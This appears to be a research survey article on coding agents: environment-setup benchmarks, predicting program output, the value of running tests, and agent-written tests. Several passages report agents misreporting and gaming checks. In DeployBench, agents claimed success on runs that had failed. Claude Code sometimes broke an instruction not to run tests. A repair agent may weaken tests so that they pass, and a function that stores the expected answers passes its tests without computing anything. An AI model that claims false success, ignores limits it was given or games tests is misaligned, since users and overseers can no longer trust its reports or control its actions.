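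Suppose a Python program reads marks from PostgreSQL, a database server, and prints their average. It uses the library `psycopg`, which its developers forgot to list among the requirements. `psycopg` in turn needs `libpq`, a C library that Python's package installer doesn't add by default. An agent could improve its setup script in stages:

| The script | Exit code zero | Imports resolved | Tests can be collected | Tests pass |
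|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the listed requirements | Yes | No | No | No |
| Also installs `psycopg` | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Also installs `libpq` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Also starts PostgreSQL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An exit code of zero means only that the script reported no failure. A tool such as Microsoft's Pyright checks imports by looking for an installed package behind each `import` line, without running the code. pytest collects tests by loading the test files and listing the tests in them. Loading the files also loads `psycopg`, which fails if `libpq` is missing. The database is needed only to run the tests.

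*EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can set up 329 Python projects and 665 Java and Kotlin projects. For a Python project to pass, the setup had to finish with exit code zero and leave no unresolved imports. Java and Kotlin projects had to compile. The benchmark excludes every project that a simple fixed script could set up. The best agent tested, GPT-4o with a bash terminal, set up 6.7 per cent of the Python projects and 29.5 per cent of the Java and Kotlin projects.

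The Python figure is low partly because the criterion is too strict. Pyright also reports missing packages that only developers need, such as tools for checking code style. On a sample of 30 projects, even scripts written by experts passed only 66.7 per cent of the time, so a score near 100 is unrealistic. The best model-based method passed 10 per cent of the time on the same sample.

*Repo2Run* (2025) describes an agent that repeatedly builds a container and tries the tests, and reports success on 86.0 per cent of 420 Python projects. Success here means that pytest can collect the tests. The developers call this definition narrow in their project description on GitLink, a code-hosting site. They suggest a stricter alternative, which requires tests to pass, and a looser one, which requires only 80 per cent of them to run. The 86.0 and 6.7 per cent results both used GPT-4o, but the criteria,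 projects and agents differed, so the gap can't be attributed to any single difference.

### The same projects under different criteria

Pan and colleagues compared several agents on 200 Python projects, under two criteria and with the same cheap model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One score is the share of projects whose tests pytest could collect. For the other, a measure they took from Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *RAT*, each project receives

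min(p, D) / D

where p is the number of tests that pass and D is the number of tests collected in a working reference environment. The score is the average over all projects.

| System | Tests can be collected | Tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| Graph2Env | 81.0% | 59.3% |
| Claude Code | 71.5% | 50.3% |
| SetupX | 52.5% | 45.9% |
| SWE-agent | 50.0% | 35.6% |
| RAT | 44.0% | 40.4% |
| Repo2Run | 42.5% | 34.7% |

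Graph2Env's score differs by more than 20 points between the two criteria, and RAT's by less than four. The ranking also changes, with SWE-agent ahead of RAT on the first score and behind it on the second. In the environments Graph2Env built successfully, 56 per cent of the failing tests stopped with an error that usually means a service, such as a PostgreSQL server, is not running.

Pan and colleagues' own system, Graph2Env, keeps a graph of what the project requires and marks which requirements it has met. For example, the graph links `import docx` to `python-docx`. Graph2Env turns the graph into a script that installs each item after its dependencies, then runs the script again in a fresh container before finishing. Claude Code instead accepted the container it had been modifying, and in 22 of its 57 failures the written instructions could not recreate that container. Only one of Graph2Env's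 38 failures was of this kind.

These scores don't show the limit of what models can do. To find D for each project, the researchers used Claude Code with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, and kept only the projects on which it collected the tests in at least one of three attempts.

SetupX did much better in its developers' own evaluation, reported in *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026). It succeeded on 92 per cent of 100 projects from EnvBench, compared with 73 per cent for Claude Code. On Pan and colleagues' projects, it was 19 points behind Claude Code. The two evaluations used different models, projects and criteria for success, and Pan and colleagues didn't let SetupX add to its store of experience as it worked. Each team's system came first in its own comparison, so the published rankings of setup agents deserve some caution.

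SetupX saves the state of the container before it tries a risky repair, because a failed installation can leave behind packages that cause errors much later. It also looks up repairs that worked on other projects, which raised its success rate from 82 to 92 per cent. Replacing its model, Qwen3.5-plus, with the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6 made no difference to the score.

Zhou and colleagues used two more model-based agents to judge success. The prosecutor inspects the environment, runs the tests, tries some of the documented commands and lists suspected faults. The judge then checks each one with its own commands, and the environment passes if the judge confirms none of the faults. By this standard, the success signals of three specialised setup tools gave rates that were 23 to 52 percentage points too high. EnvBench's agent passed the static import check on 90 per cent of projects, but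 only 38 per cent passed when the prosecutor tried to import the libraries. The standard may favour SetupX, which runs similar checks on its own work before it finishes.

Weaker checks remain in use because they take little time and computation. *EnvAgent* (November 2026) introduces another benchmark named EnvBench, with 54 projects. Most of its checks run short commands in the finished container without running the full application.

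### Running the experiment from a paper

Passing a project's tests may still not be what the user wants. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *DeployBench*, asked agents to set up the software behind 51 research tasks so that an experiment from the paper would run. Each agent got the paper, the code and a new Linux machine without graphics drivers, and was not allowed to use Docker, the most common program for running containers. A hidden check then ran a small version of the experiment. All five models used the same harness, OpenHands:

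| Model | Tasks solved, of 51 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26 | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 | 47.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 14 | 27.5% |
| Grok-4.20 | 6 | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 4 | 7.8% |

The hidden check had a general part, which tested for crashes, missing dependencies and compile errors, and a specific part, which tested for the results that the particular experiment should produce. Of the 255 runs, 74 passed both parts and 99 passed only the general one. With the general part alone, the success rate would have been 68 per cent instead of 29.

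In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent ended the run itself, and in 60 of those it reported success. One task concerned AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a language model by training only a small number of parameters. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the method's library, tried it on a toy model and reported success. But it had not installed a package for downloading language models, which the paper's experiment also needed, so the hidden check failed.

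GPT-5.3-Codex did well on SILT, a data storage system from 2011. SILT's code no longer compiled, partly because it used operations that TBB, Intel's library for parallel programs, had since dropped. GPT-5.4-Mini substituted some names, got stuck and accurately reported partial success. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line file that translates the old TBB operations into modern C++, changed eight other files, and produced a program that passed. The repair took ordinary programming, and installing packages alone would not have been enough.

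### A small model for setup scripts

The agents in these comparisons run commands and read the results. In *PIPer*, Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to write the whole setup script in one go. They started with Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a home computer, and trained it in two stages.

In the first stage, it learned to imitate 2,500 scripts by the larger Qwen3-32B. The researchers kept only scripts that had finished with exit code zero, whether or not every import was resolved. The second stage was reinforcement learning, but without running the scripts, since that would have required a great many containers. Instead, GPT-4.1 read each script and predicted its exit code and the number of unresolved imports, n. The reward was

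- −1 if the reply contained no script,
- 0 if the predicted exit code was not zero,
- max(1 − n/100, 0) otherwise.

A script with 20 predicted import problems would earn 0.8, although EnvBench would count it as a failure. The model could therefore learn from partial progress on projects it never fully set up.

| Model | EnvBench: solved per attempt, of 329 | Repo2Run: solved within five attempts, of 420 |
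|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 2.6 | 32 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 11.8 | 77 |
| Imitation only | 13.0 | 98 |
| PIPer (both stages) | 19 | 103 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.2 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 67 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 106 |

PIPer matched GPT-4o on EnvBench and nearly matched GPT-5 on Repo2Run's projects. The EnvBench figures include projects PIPer was trained on, but it was trained on none of Repo2Run's, so it had not merely memorised solutions. But the skill is narrow. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 80 varied tasks that agents solve over many steps, the untrained model solved eight and PIPer solved four. After only the first stage of training, imitation, the model solved two, which suggests that this stage caused the decline.

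The table also shows that a model does much worse when it writes a script without seeing any results. GPT-4o solved 67 of Repo2Run's 420 projects (16 per cent) within five attempts, writing each script without feedback. Inside the Repo2Run agent, it solved 86 per cent. The starting containers differed, but that is unlikely to explain most of the 70-point gap.

### Environments for training coding agents

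Reinforcement learning from test results needs a working environment for every task. If a required database is missing, a correct repair fails its tests and earns the same reward as a wrong one. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnvPilot* that an agent may then learn from setup errors instead of from the code. Their setup agent succeeded on 75 per cent of 112 projects in nine languages, leaving the rest unusable for this kind of training.

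People used to do much of this work by hand. According to Kovrigin and colleagues, SWE-bench took substantial manual effort even though it covers only 12 Python projects. Automatic setup makes far larger collections possible, but to score an agent's changes, a trainer also needs a command that rebuilds the project after each edit and a parser that turns the test output into a list of which tests passed. *RepoLaunch* (2026) describes a system that installs the project and produces both.

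*Change2Task* (2026) derives further tasks from past changes to a project that already runs, which spreads the work of setting up the project across many tasks.

Projects that fail automatic setup drop out of the training data. Kovrigin and colleagues cite SWE-rebench, a large collection effort that set up only 31 per cent of the Python projects it tried. The projects it did set up are presumably easier to build, so agents trained on them may get little practice with the difficult builds on which they most often fail.

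## Running a program compared with predicting what it will do

Agents need an environment mainly to run code, and setting one up is a lot of work. A model that could tell what a program does by reading it could skip much of that work.

Predicting a program's output means working it out from the source text and the input, without running the program. A run shows what the program did on one machine with one input, whereas a prediction can be wrong. But a prediction needs no compiler, libraries or database, and a model can make one about code that doesn't build yet.

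### Tracing a loop by hand

This Python loop, slightly shortened, comes from a contest solution in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), a benchmark of output prediction. `S` is a string of zeros and ones:

```python
cnt0 = cnt1 = ans = 0
for ch in S:
    if ch == '0':
        new0, new1 = 1, cnt0 + cnt1
    else:
        new0, new1 = cnt1, cnt0 + 1
    ans += new1
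    cnt0, cnt1 = new0, new1
print(ans)
```

For the input `00110`, a person or a model can follow it in five steps:

| Character read | `cnt0` | `cnt1` | `ans` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The program prints 9. The benchmark's longer input is `01` repeated 501 times, which makes the loop run 1,002 times. A model that got each step right 99.9 per cent of the time would finish five steps correctly 99.5 per cent of the time, but 1,002 steps only 37 per cent of the time.

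With this input, though, a reader can skip most of the steps, because a pattern soon appears. `cnt1` is always 2 on even steps and goes 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,000 on odd ones. The odd steps add 250,500 to `ans` and the even ones add 1,002, so the program prints 251,502. If the same characters came in random order, there would be no such pattern, and the reader would have to work through every step. The length of a run is therefore only a rough measure of how hard its output is to predict.

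### Facts that are not in the source

Some programs are impossible to predict from their text, however short they are:

```python
from datetime import date

marks = [int(line) for line in open("marks.txt")]
print(date.today(), sum(marks) / len(marks))
```

The output depends on the computer's clock and a file. An agent with access to the machine can look up both with simple commands and then predict the output without running this program. It can also look up the version of an installed library and often read its source. Other facts are harder to look up. What the C function `average` does with an empty array depends on the processor, so a prediction that ignores the processor will be wrong on some machines.

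Models also go wrong because they haven't read enough of the project. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, give an example from Django, in which two patches (proposed code changes) print the last two digits of a year:

```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
```

Two Django patches both seem to give 76 for the year 476, and a model that looked only at the patches judged them equivalent. But the first patch crashes because it passes a number to `format`, which this Django file redefines to expect a date. The model found the error once its instructions required it to trace each call and give evidence for each claim.

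With those instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly judged 93 per cent of 200 agent-written patches for SWE-bench tasks, compared with 87 per cent without the instructions. Half of the patches were correct, and the model could search the project but not run it. Most of the errors it still made with the instructions came from assuming what a function did, guessing a library's behaviour from a name because the source was missing, or dismissing a difference that mattered. The task was easier than checking a patch in ordinary work, because the model had the developers' correct fix to compare with.

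### Training a model on recorded runs

CRUXEval, a 2024 benchmark, made output prediction a standard test. It has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Given a function, the model must either predict the output for a given input or find an input that produces a given output.

In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model, Code World Model, specifically to predict execution. The team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables as each line ran. For a loop that adds up the marks 70, 80 and 90, such a record shows `sum` at 0, 70, 150 and 240, along with the lines that changed it. The model learned to continue these records by predicting which line runs next and what the variables then hold.

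On CRUXEval's output task, the model scored 66.6 per cent when it had to answer at once, 87.7 per cent when it first wrote out the full record, and 94.3 per cent when it first reasoned in ordinary language. The reasoning took more than twice as many tokens as the record.

The Meta team also tested whether this skill helps with real bugs. They trained smaller models of 8 billion parameters, adding one kind of training data at a time:

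| Training data added | CRUXEval, output | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| Pull requests from GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| Also execution records | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| Also recorded agent sessions | 74.5% | 22.1% |

The execution records raised output prediction by 29 points but did not change bug fixing performance. Predicting what a short function returns seems to have little to do with what limited these models on whole projects. However, *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) reports that models improved correctness on contest problems by up to 5.5 per cent by predicting how their own solutions would behave and picking the best one. The paper still describes consistent gains on practical tasks as an open challenge.

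Code World Model also predicted whether programs would ever stop, and was right about 94 per cent of the time on 230 small Python programs, half of which run forever. Qwen3-32B did equally well, so Code World Model's training on execution records probably doesn't explain its accuracy. Neither result conflicts with Turing's proof that no method can answer this question correctly for every program.

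### Where the predictions break down

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, examined the errors of Code World Model. Strings made up 46 per cent of CRUXEval's outputs but 73 per cent of the model's wrong answers, excluding runs that hit the token limit. When Rahmani nested five simple operations on numbers, lists or other non-string data, the model got every case right, though each type had only ten cases. With five nested string operations, it got 25 per cent right.

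Models have trouble splitting the string `a-.-.b` at `-.`, which Rahmani attributes to tokenization. The characters `-.` form a single token when they stand alone, but the model receives `a-.-.b` as the tokens `a`, `-`, `.-`, `.` and `b`, none of which is the separator. Python compares characters, so tokenization doesn't affect it.

Long runs caused a different failure. In one test, each line of the program rearranged the values of five variables, and accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines. But when Rahmani supplied the correct next line at every step, the model still got 90 per cent right after 128 lines. It could update the variables well enough, but it lost track of which line came next and made up lines that weren't in the program.

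The 2026 benchmark with the zeros and ones tested newer models on longer programs. It has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly contest solutions. Each program comes with an input that gives a short run and one that gives a longer run. Models also had to give the values of certain variables partway through a loop in the longer run, and again just after the loop. They had no tools:

| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
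|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

The models did far better when they could reason at length before answering, which lets them write out the steps. Length alone may not explain the drop on longer runs, because the longer inputs also led to different values and branches of the code. Programs with more branches were not consistently harder to predict.

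Thirty of the cases used one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. GPT-5.6 Sol got 6 of 120 questions about it right, and the other models got none right. One routine can't represent library code in general, but these results show that a strong model can fail almost completely on ordinary published code that a computer runs without trouble.

### Simulated test runs

QualityFlow, a system from researchers at Amazon and two universities, uses prediction in place of some test runs. In one problem, the model must write a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character, with the test that `remove_Occ("hello","l")` gives `"heo"`. After writing a program, the model predicts its result by working through it step by step on the test's input, a method the developers call Imagined Execution. The system accepts the program only if the predicted results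 match every expected result. Otherwise, it debugs the program.

In their survey of harnesses, Fu and colleagues cite QualityFlow as evidence that simulated runs can reach a precision and recall of at least 98 per cent. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the model accepts. They suggest that simulation may be enough for many correctable bugs, but that real runs are needed for crashes, running out of memory, errors at the limits of the input range and slowdowns.

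The 98 per cent comes from an easy setting. *QualityFlow* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the figures for MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 81 per cent of those problems from a single prompt, so a checker that accepted every program would already have a precision of about 81 per cent. The model also simulated the same tests that were used to grade the programs. The whole system solved 13.2 percentage points more problems than a single prompt did on MBPP, and 1.6 points more on a version of the benchmark with more thorough tests.

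The benchmark's rules forbid running these tests during the attempt because that would give away the answers. QualityFlow simulated them for this reason, not because simulation worked better. When it debugs a program, it uses a real Python interpreter to run tests it has written itself.

The survey's list of faults that need real runs also includes some that a model can predict without one. A model can easily predict that `average` divides by zero on an empty array if it checks that case, which a person writing tests would also have to think of. But it can only estimate speed and memory use, because they depend on the machine.

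### Fixing bugs with and without running code

Agents run code often. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,745 published records of agents working on SWE-bench tasks and found an average of 8.8 test runs per task, ranging from 2.0 for GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent to 18.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands. Agents ran more of their tests late in a session, and late runs were more likely to pass.

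To find out what these runs achieve, they gave three agents the same 200 tasks under five levels of access, 3,000 attempts in all. Half of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the benchmark. Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex ran GPT-5.2, and OpenCode, an open-source harness, ran Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an older and much weaker model. At the lowest level, the harness told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the project's dependencies were missing. The agent could still read and search every file. The middle levels gave it a budget of one or three test runs, or just asked it to keep the cost in mind. This table gives the share of tasks solved:

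| Agent | Tasks | No runs | Budget of one | Budget of three | Cost reminder | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63% | 61% | 62% | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64% | 64% | 65% | 67% | 67% |
| Codex | Lite | 74% | 68% | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Codex | Verified | 73% | 72% | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7% | 14% | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13% | 17% | 11% | 13% | 14% |

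Claude Code and Codex scored an average of 1.25 points higher with unlimited runs, a difference that is not statistically significant. Without runs, Claude Code used 56 per cent fewer tokens on Lite and 62 per cent fewer on Verified, and finished in about half the time. Codex used 14 per cent fewer tokens on Lite and 1 per cent fewer on Verified.

The middle columns are harder to interpret because the agents were only asked to keep to their budgets. With a budget of one test run, Claude Code tried more than six per task. OpenCode did best with that budget, apparently because the output from unlimited testing filled its context window, and it then often submitted no patch.

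Lin and colleagues also looked at why running code made so little difference. On tasks that Claude Code and Codex solved both with and without running code, the agents found the right file over 95 per cent of the time either way. Only about half of the runs Claude Code made before its first edit on those tasks gave a useful clue to where the bug was. In more than half of their attempts, the two agents made a single edit and did not revise it.

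The runs also failed to expose bad patches. Of the failed attempts in which the agent had run tests after an edit, 81 per cent of Claude Code's and all of Codex's included at least one such run that passed. Some of those passes may have come from an earlier version of the patch. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, with 84 such failures for Claude Code in one table and 58 in another. Even so, a pass on the agent's own tests was clearly weak evidence that the patch was right, partly because those tests differ from the hidden ones.

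These results help explain why models fix many more bugs when they can read files, run tests and retry than when they can't do any of these. Most of that gain probably comes from reading the project and working over several turns.

### How far the result carries

The first weakness is that the ban on runs was incomplete. Claude Code sometimes ignored it, and got about four usable test results per ten tasks. When the researchers blocked the commands on Verified, it solved 63 per cent of tasks, against 67 per cent with unlimited runs. Codex hardly ever broke the ban and did about as well without runs as with them, so violations don't explain the overall result. But all the agents also kept a basic Python interpreter, which they could use to check, for example, what a search pattern matches, so "no runs" means only no runs of the project.

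With 100 tasks per row, the study could also miss a modest benefit. Across the 400 pairs of attempts by Claude Code and Codex, 21 succeeded only with unlimited runs and 16 succeeded only without them. By a rough calculation, those counts are consistent with anything from a gain of about 4 percentage points from unlimited runs to a loss of nearly 2.

Memory may also have helped, because the tasks are bug fixes in well-known Python projects and a model that remembers a fix has less need to test it. Lin and colleagues argue against this explanation, pointing out that OpenCode shows the same pattern even though its model's training ended before SWE-bench Verified appeared. This is weak evidence, because Verified is drawn from a 2023 benchmark whose fixes were already public. Stronger evidence is that only 24 per cent of Claude Code's patches, and 1 per cent of Codex's, were identical whether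 or not the agent ran code. The agents were therefore mostly not reciting fixes word for word, though they could still have remembered where the bug was.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 date from 2025 and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B from 2024. The result could differ for newer models, which may predict more accurately and need fewer runs, or may write better tests and get more information from each run.

Some developers who use agents on their own products report the opposite of what the study found, saying that an agent loses most of its usefulness without a working environment. Differences between their work and the study's could explain this. A private product isn't in the training data, and its behaviour may depend on a server, a database and a browser working together. The study also ran every patch against hidden tests after the agent finished, whereas in ordinary work the developer has to run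 the code if the agent doesn't.

### When a run is worth its cost

A run is worth making if it is likely enough to change what the agent does next and the improvement is worth more than the tokens and time. If the small differences for Claude Code are real, unlimited runs used about 3.5 million extra tokens for each additional bug fixed on Verified and 8.9 million on Lite. Those tokens would cost roughly $4 and $11 at the price per token that Vals AI recorded for Claude Opus 5. Prices and ways of counting tokens differ, but these amounts are small compared with the cost of an hour of a programmer's time. Doing without runs may save more by removing the need to set up and maintain an environment for each project.

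The study did not find that runs helped more on complicated bugs. On the 13 Verified tasks whose correct fix changed the code in at least four places, Claude Code solved six without runs and three with them. Thirteen tasks are too few to show that running code does harm.

The kind of task probably matters more than its size. Lin and colleagues themselves expect execution to help with speeding up a program, which requires measuring which parts are slow, and with security faults that appear only while the program runs. Execution should also help with builds and environment setup, because they depend on what is installed on the machine. GPT-4o, for example, set up far more Python projects inside an agent that could try its commands than when it wrote scripts without being able to try them.

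Running code also helps when a language or library is unfamiliar, because the model can't rely on what it has learned. GPT-5 solved nearly all of the Idris exercises only once it had compiler messages and test results. An agent asked to imitate a program whose source is missing has to run that program to find out what it does. Running a program also gives the user the result of a long calculation. The Collatz search over a million starting numbers took about a second to run.

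## Running tests, writing tests and what a pass shows

Running a program shows what it does with an input, but not whether that is what it should do. A test also compares the result with an expected one, which comes from a test oracle. The oracle can be a value worked out by hand, a trusted second program, the saved output of an earlier version, or a general rule, for example that an average mark can't exceed the highest mark.

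Most projects come with tests that their developers wrote, and an agent can run those. It can also write, change or delete tests while it works. It cannot run, change or delete the hidden tests that graders use afterwards.

Suppose a test suite has the inputs x₁, …, xₙ and the expected outputs y₁, …, yₙ. If the program passes, then in that run, on that machine,

program(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n

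When a program passes n tests, it is correct on those n inputs if the expected outputs match the specification. If an expected output is wrong, the program is wrong on that input too. The pass alone does not show whether the program is correct on any other input.

### A program that stores the answers

The small test suite for `average` in the first section had three cases. This Python function passes all of them:

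```python
def average(marks):
    answers = {(70, 80, 90): 80, (5,): 5, (-4, 4): 0}
    return answers.get(tuple(marks), 0)
```

This program for `average` looks up the three expected answers and returns 0 for every other list. Storing answers can be a sound approach when the table covers every input. For example, a function that gives the number of days in each month of a non-leap year can be a table of twelve numbers, and a suite that tests all twelve months checks it completely. The table for `average` is a bad program because it leaves out nearly every list a user might enter.

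People don't normally worry about this, because a programmer who wants to compute an average has no reason to write a table of expected values instead. How much a pass shows therefore depends on how the program was written. A table is a real possibility if the program's author could see the expected values and mainly wanted a pass, but it would almost certainly fail on inputs that someone else chose afterwards.

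The size of this effect is easy to work out for random inputs. If a program is wrong on a share p of all inputs, and a tester draws n of them independently, the program passes every test with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

The overflow in the C version of `average` affects about a quarter of all two-element arrays, so ten random arrays would all miss it only 6 per cent of the time. A fault that affects one input in 10,000 would go undetected in 1,000 random tests about 90 per cent of the time.

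### Oracles for inputs that nobody chose

Random testing needs an oracle that works on inputs nobody has seen before. Programmers have several ways to get one:

| Technique | What the tester does | What counts as a failure | Applied to `average` in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Runs the program on many generated inputs, often random ones | Usually a crash | Finds the crash on an empty array, but misses the overflow |
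| Property-based testing | States a rule for all valid inputs and has a library search for a counterexample | An input that breaks the rule | The average must lie between the lowest and highest marks, which the overflow violates |
| Differential testing | Runs the same inputs through separately written programs | Different outputs | A Python version gives 2,000,000,000 where the C version gives −147,483,648 |
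| Metamorphic testing | Changes an input in a way whose effect on the output is known | A different effect | Reversing the marks must not change the average, but the overflow passes this check |

Generated inputs are useful because, as Anthropic's Frontier Red Team points out, a developer who didn't think to test an unusual case probably didn't consider it when writing the code either. The team's example of a property to test is that converting data to JSON and back must return the original data. When a property-based testing library finds a counterexample, it usually also looks for a simpler input that fails in the same way, which is called shrinking.

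Properties can be too weak, however. A function that always returns the first mark also gives a result between the lowest and the highest.

### One misunderstanding in both the code and the test

An agent that writes both a program and its tests can overlook the same case in both. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django. A function had to reject its `real_apps` argument if it had the wrong type, and a model's first patch began the check with `if real_apps:`. Python treats an empty list as false, so the check never ran for one. An agent that overlooks empty lists will probably test the patch with a non-empty list, so the patch passes and the bug remains. Asking the same agent for more tests may not help, because it reads the request the same way each time. In the Django example, a separately written test tried an empty list, and the model changed the line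 to `if real_apps is not None:`.

Models differ enormously in how often they write tests. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined public records of six models that had worked on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
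| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

The models also differ in skill, so the table doesn't show that tests are useless. The count also leaves out quick checks that a model types straight into the shell without saving a test file. The researchers therefore repeated the tasks with four of the models, changing the prompt to encourage or discourage new test files. The agents started or stopped writing test files on 37 to 93 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

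The content of the files may explain part of this. They had more print statements than assertions, which fail if a condition is false. Only the model that reads a printed value judges whether it is correct, and that model also wrote the patch.

### Separate agents for testing and repair

ExecCritic, the system that Tao and colleagues built, gives the two jobs to two agents that don't share a history:

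1. The Test agent reads the issue and the faulty project. It writes a test, the exact command that runs it and a short description of the required behaviour.
2. The harness runs the test on the unrepaired project, where it must fail cleanly. A test that already passes there can't detect the bug. The agent has five attempts.
3. The harness freezes the first test that qualifies, so nobody can change it afterwards.
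4. The Repair agent writes a patch without having seen the test, and the harness runs the test on it.
5. If the patch passes, the harness submits it at once. If it fails, the Repair agent sees the output and can revise the patch up to five times. It can also submit a failing patch if it judges the test to be wrong.

If no test qualifies, the harness submits the first patch as it stands. Hidden tests then grade the result.

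Both agents used Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. The researchers varied where the tests came from and, separately, whether the Repair agent had extra training. They call a test valid if it fails on the faulty project and passes after the developers' own fix. The last two columns give the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

| Source of the tests | Valid tests | Untrained Repair agent | Trained Repair agent |
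|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's hidden tests for the bug | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

With the same Repair agent, weak tests lowered the solve rate by about four points and strong tests raised it by about four. The loss must come mainly from tests that reject correct patches, because the Repair agent may then alter them until they are incorrect. A test that accepts a bad patch does no harm here, since the harness would have submitted the same patch without the test.

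The Test agent first learned from 5,000 recorded sessions of a stronger model, which raised its share of valid tests from 22.2 to 39.6 per cent. Reinforcement learning raised it further, to 62.2 per cent. An invalid test earned nothing. A valid one earned more the better it separated correct patches from incorrect ones, measured by

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct patches accepted + share of incorrect patches rejected)

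The reward was 1 for perfectly separating correct patches from incorrect ones, 0.5 for a balanced accuracy of at least 0.8 but below 1, and 0.2 for anything lower. A test that accepts all four correct patches and rejects two of four incorrect ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.75, so its reward is 0.2.

The trained pair's solve rate was 11.4 points higher than that of the original Repair agent alone, though the pair also used more computation. About seven of those points came from training the Repair agent, not from the tests.

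The method helped much less on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol served as both the Test agent and the Repair agent, tests raised its score from 81.5 to 85.7 per cent on Verified, but only from 61.6 to 62.3 per cent on Pro. Pro tasks have an average of about 14 hidden tests for the requested change, compared with three on Verified, but ExecCritic's Test agent concentrates on one behaviour. Feedback from the hidden tests would have raised the Pro score to 73.4 per cent, so better tests would have helped the Repair agent.

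Tao and colleagues acknowledge that separating the agents doesn't make their errors independent. Both agents read the same issue and can misread it in the same way if its wording is misleading.

However, *REAgent* (2026), which describes another repair system, reports that imperfect tests can still improve results substantially. Only 13 per cent of the generated tests were correct without the system's own method, and 23 to 46 per cent were correct with it. A bad test does less harm if the agent recognises that it is bad, so how good tests must be to help probably differs between systems.

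### Asking for a particular testing technique

A user could also tell the agent to test better. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (2026), Dan Luu tried 26 versions of such an instruction. The agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, had to implement Zstd, a widely used compression format, in Rust. According to Luu's earlier post about the same task, agents get the format's published specification but no internet access and none of the tests. He ran each instruction 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at higher effort, and counted the runs that passed every hidden test.

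Some prompts named a technique, such as fuzzing or differential testing. Others named a library or a tool for formal verification. One just added "Make no mistakes", and one added nothing. Luu also tried four skills, which are files of instructions that an agent can open when it needs them. Three were published, and he wrote the fourth.

Before looking at the results he recorded six predictions:

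- Test-driven development, in which the programmer writes each test before the code it checks, would do worse than average (55 per cent confidence).
- Formal methods would not do better than average (52 per cent).
- "Make no mistakes" would not beat no instruction (95 per cent).
- None of the three published skills would help (55 to 65 per cent each).

By his count, all six predictions came true, but the one about formal methods was right for the wrong reason. The agents hardly used these methods properly, whereas he had expected them to use the methods competently but gain little on a simple problem. He had also privately expected the proof language Lean to do well among the formal tools and his own skill to do badly, and he was wrong about both.

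No technique did much better than the rest, and the agents without any extra instruction scored well above average. Luu's own skill ranked first, followed by two prompts for property-based testing. Those two prompts were the same in practice because every agent told to use property-based testing chose a library called proptest. At the higher effort setting, prompts for random testing did slightly better on average than prompts for formal methods.

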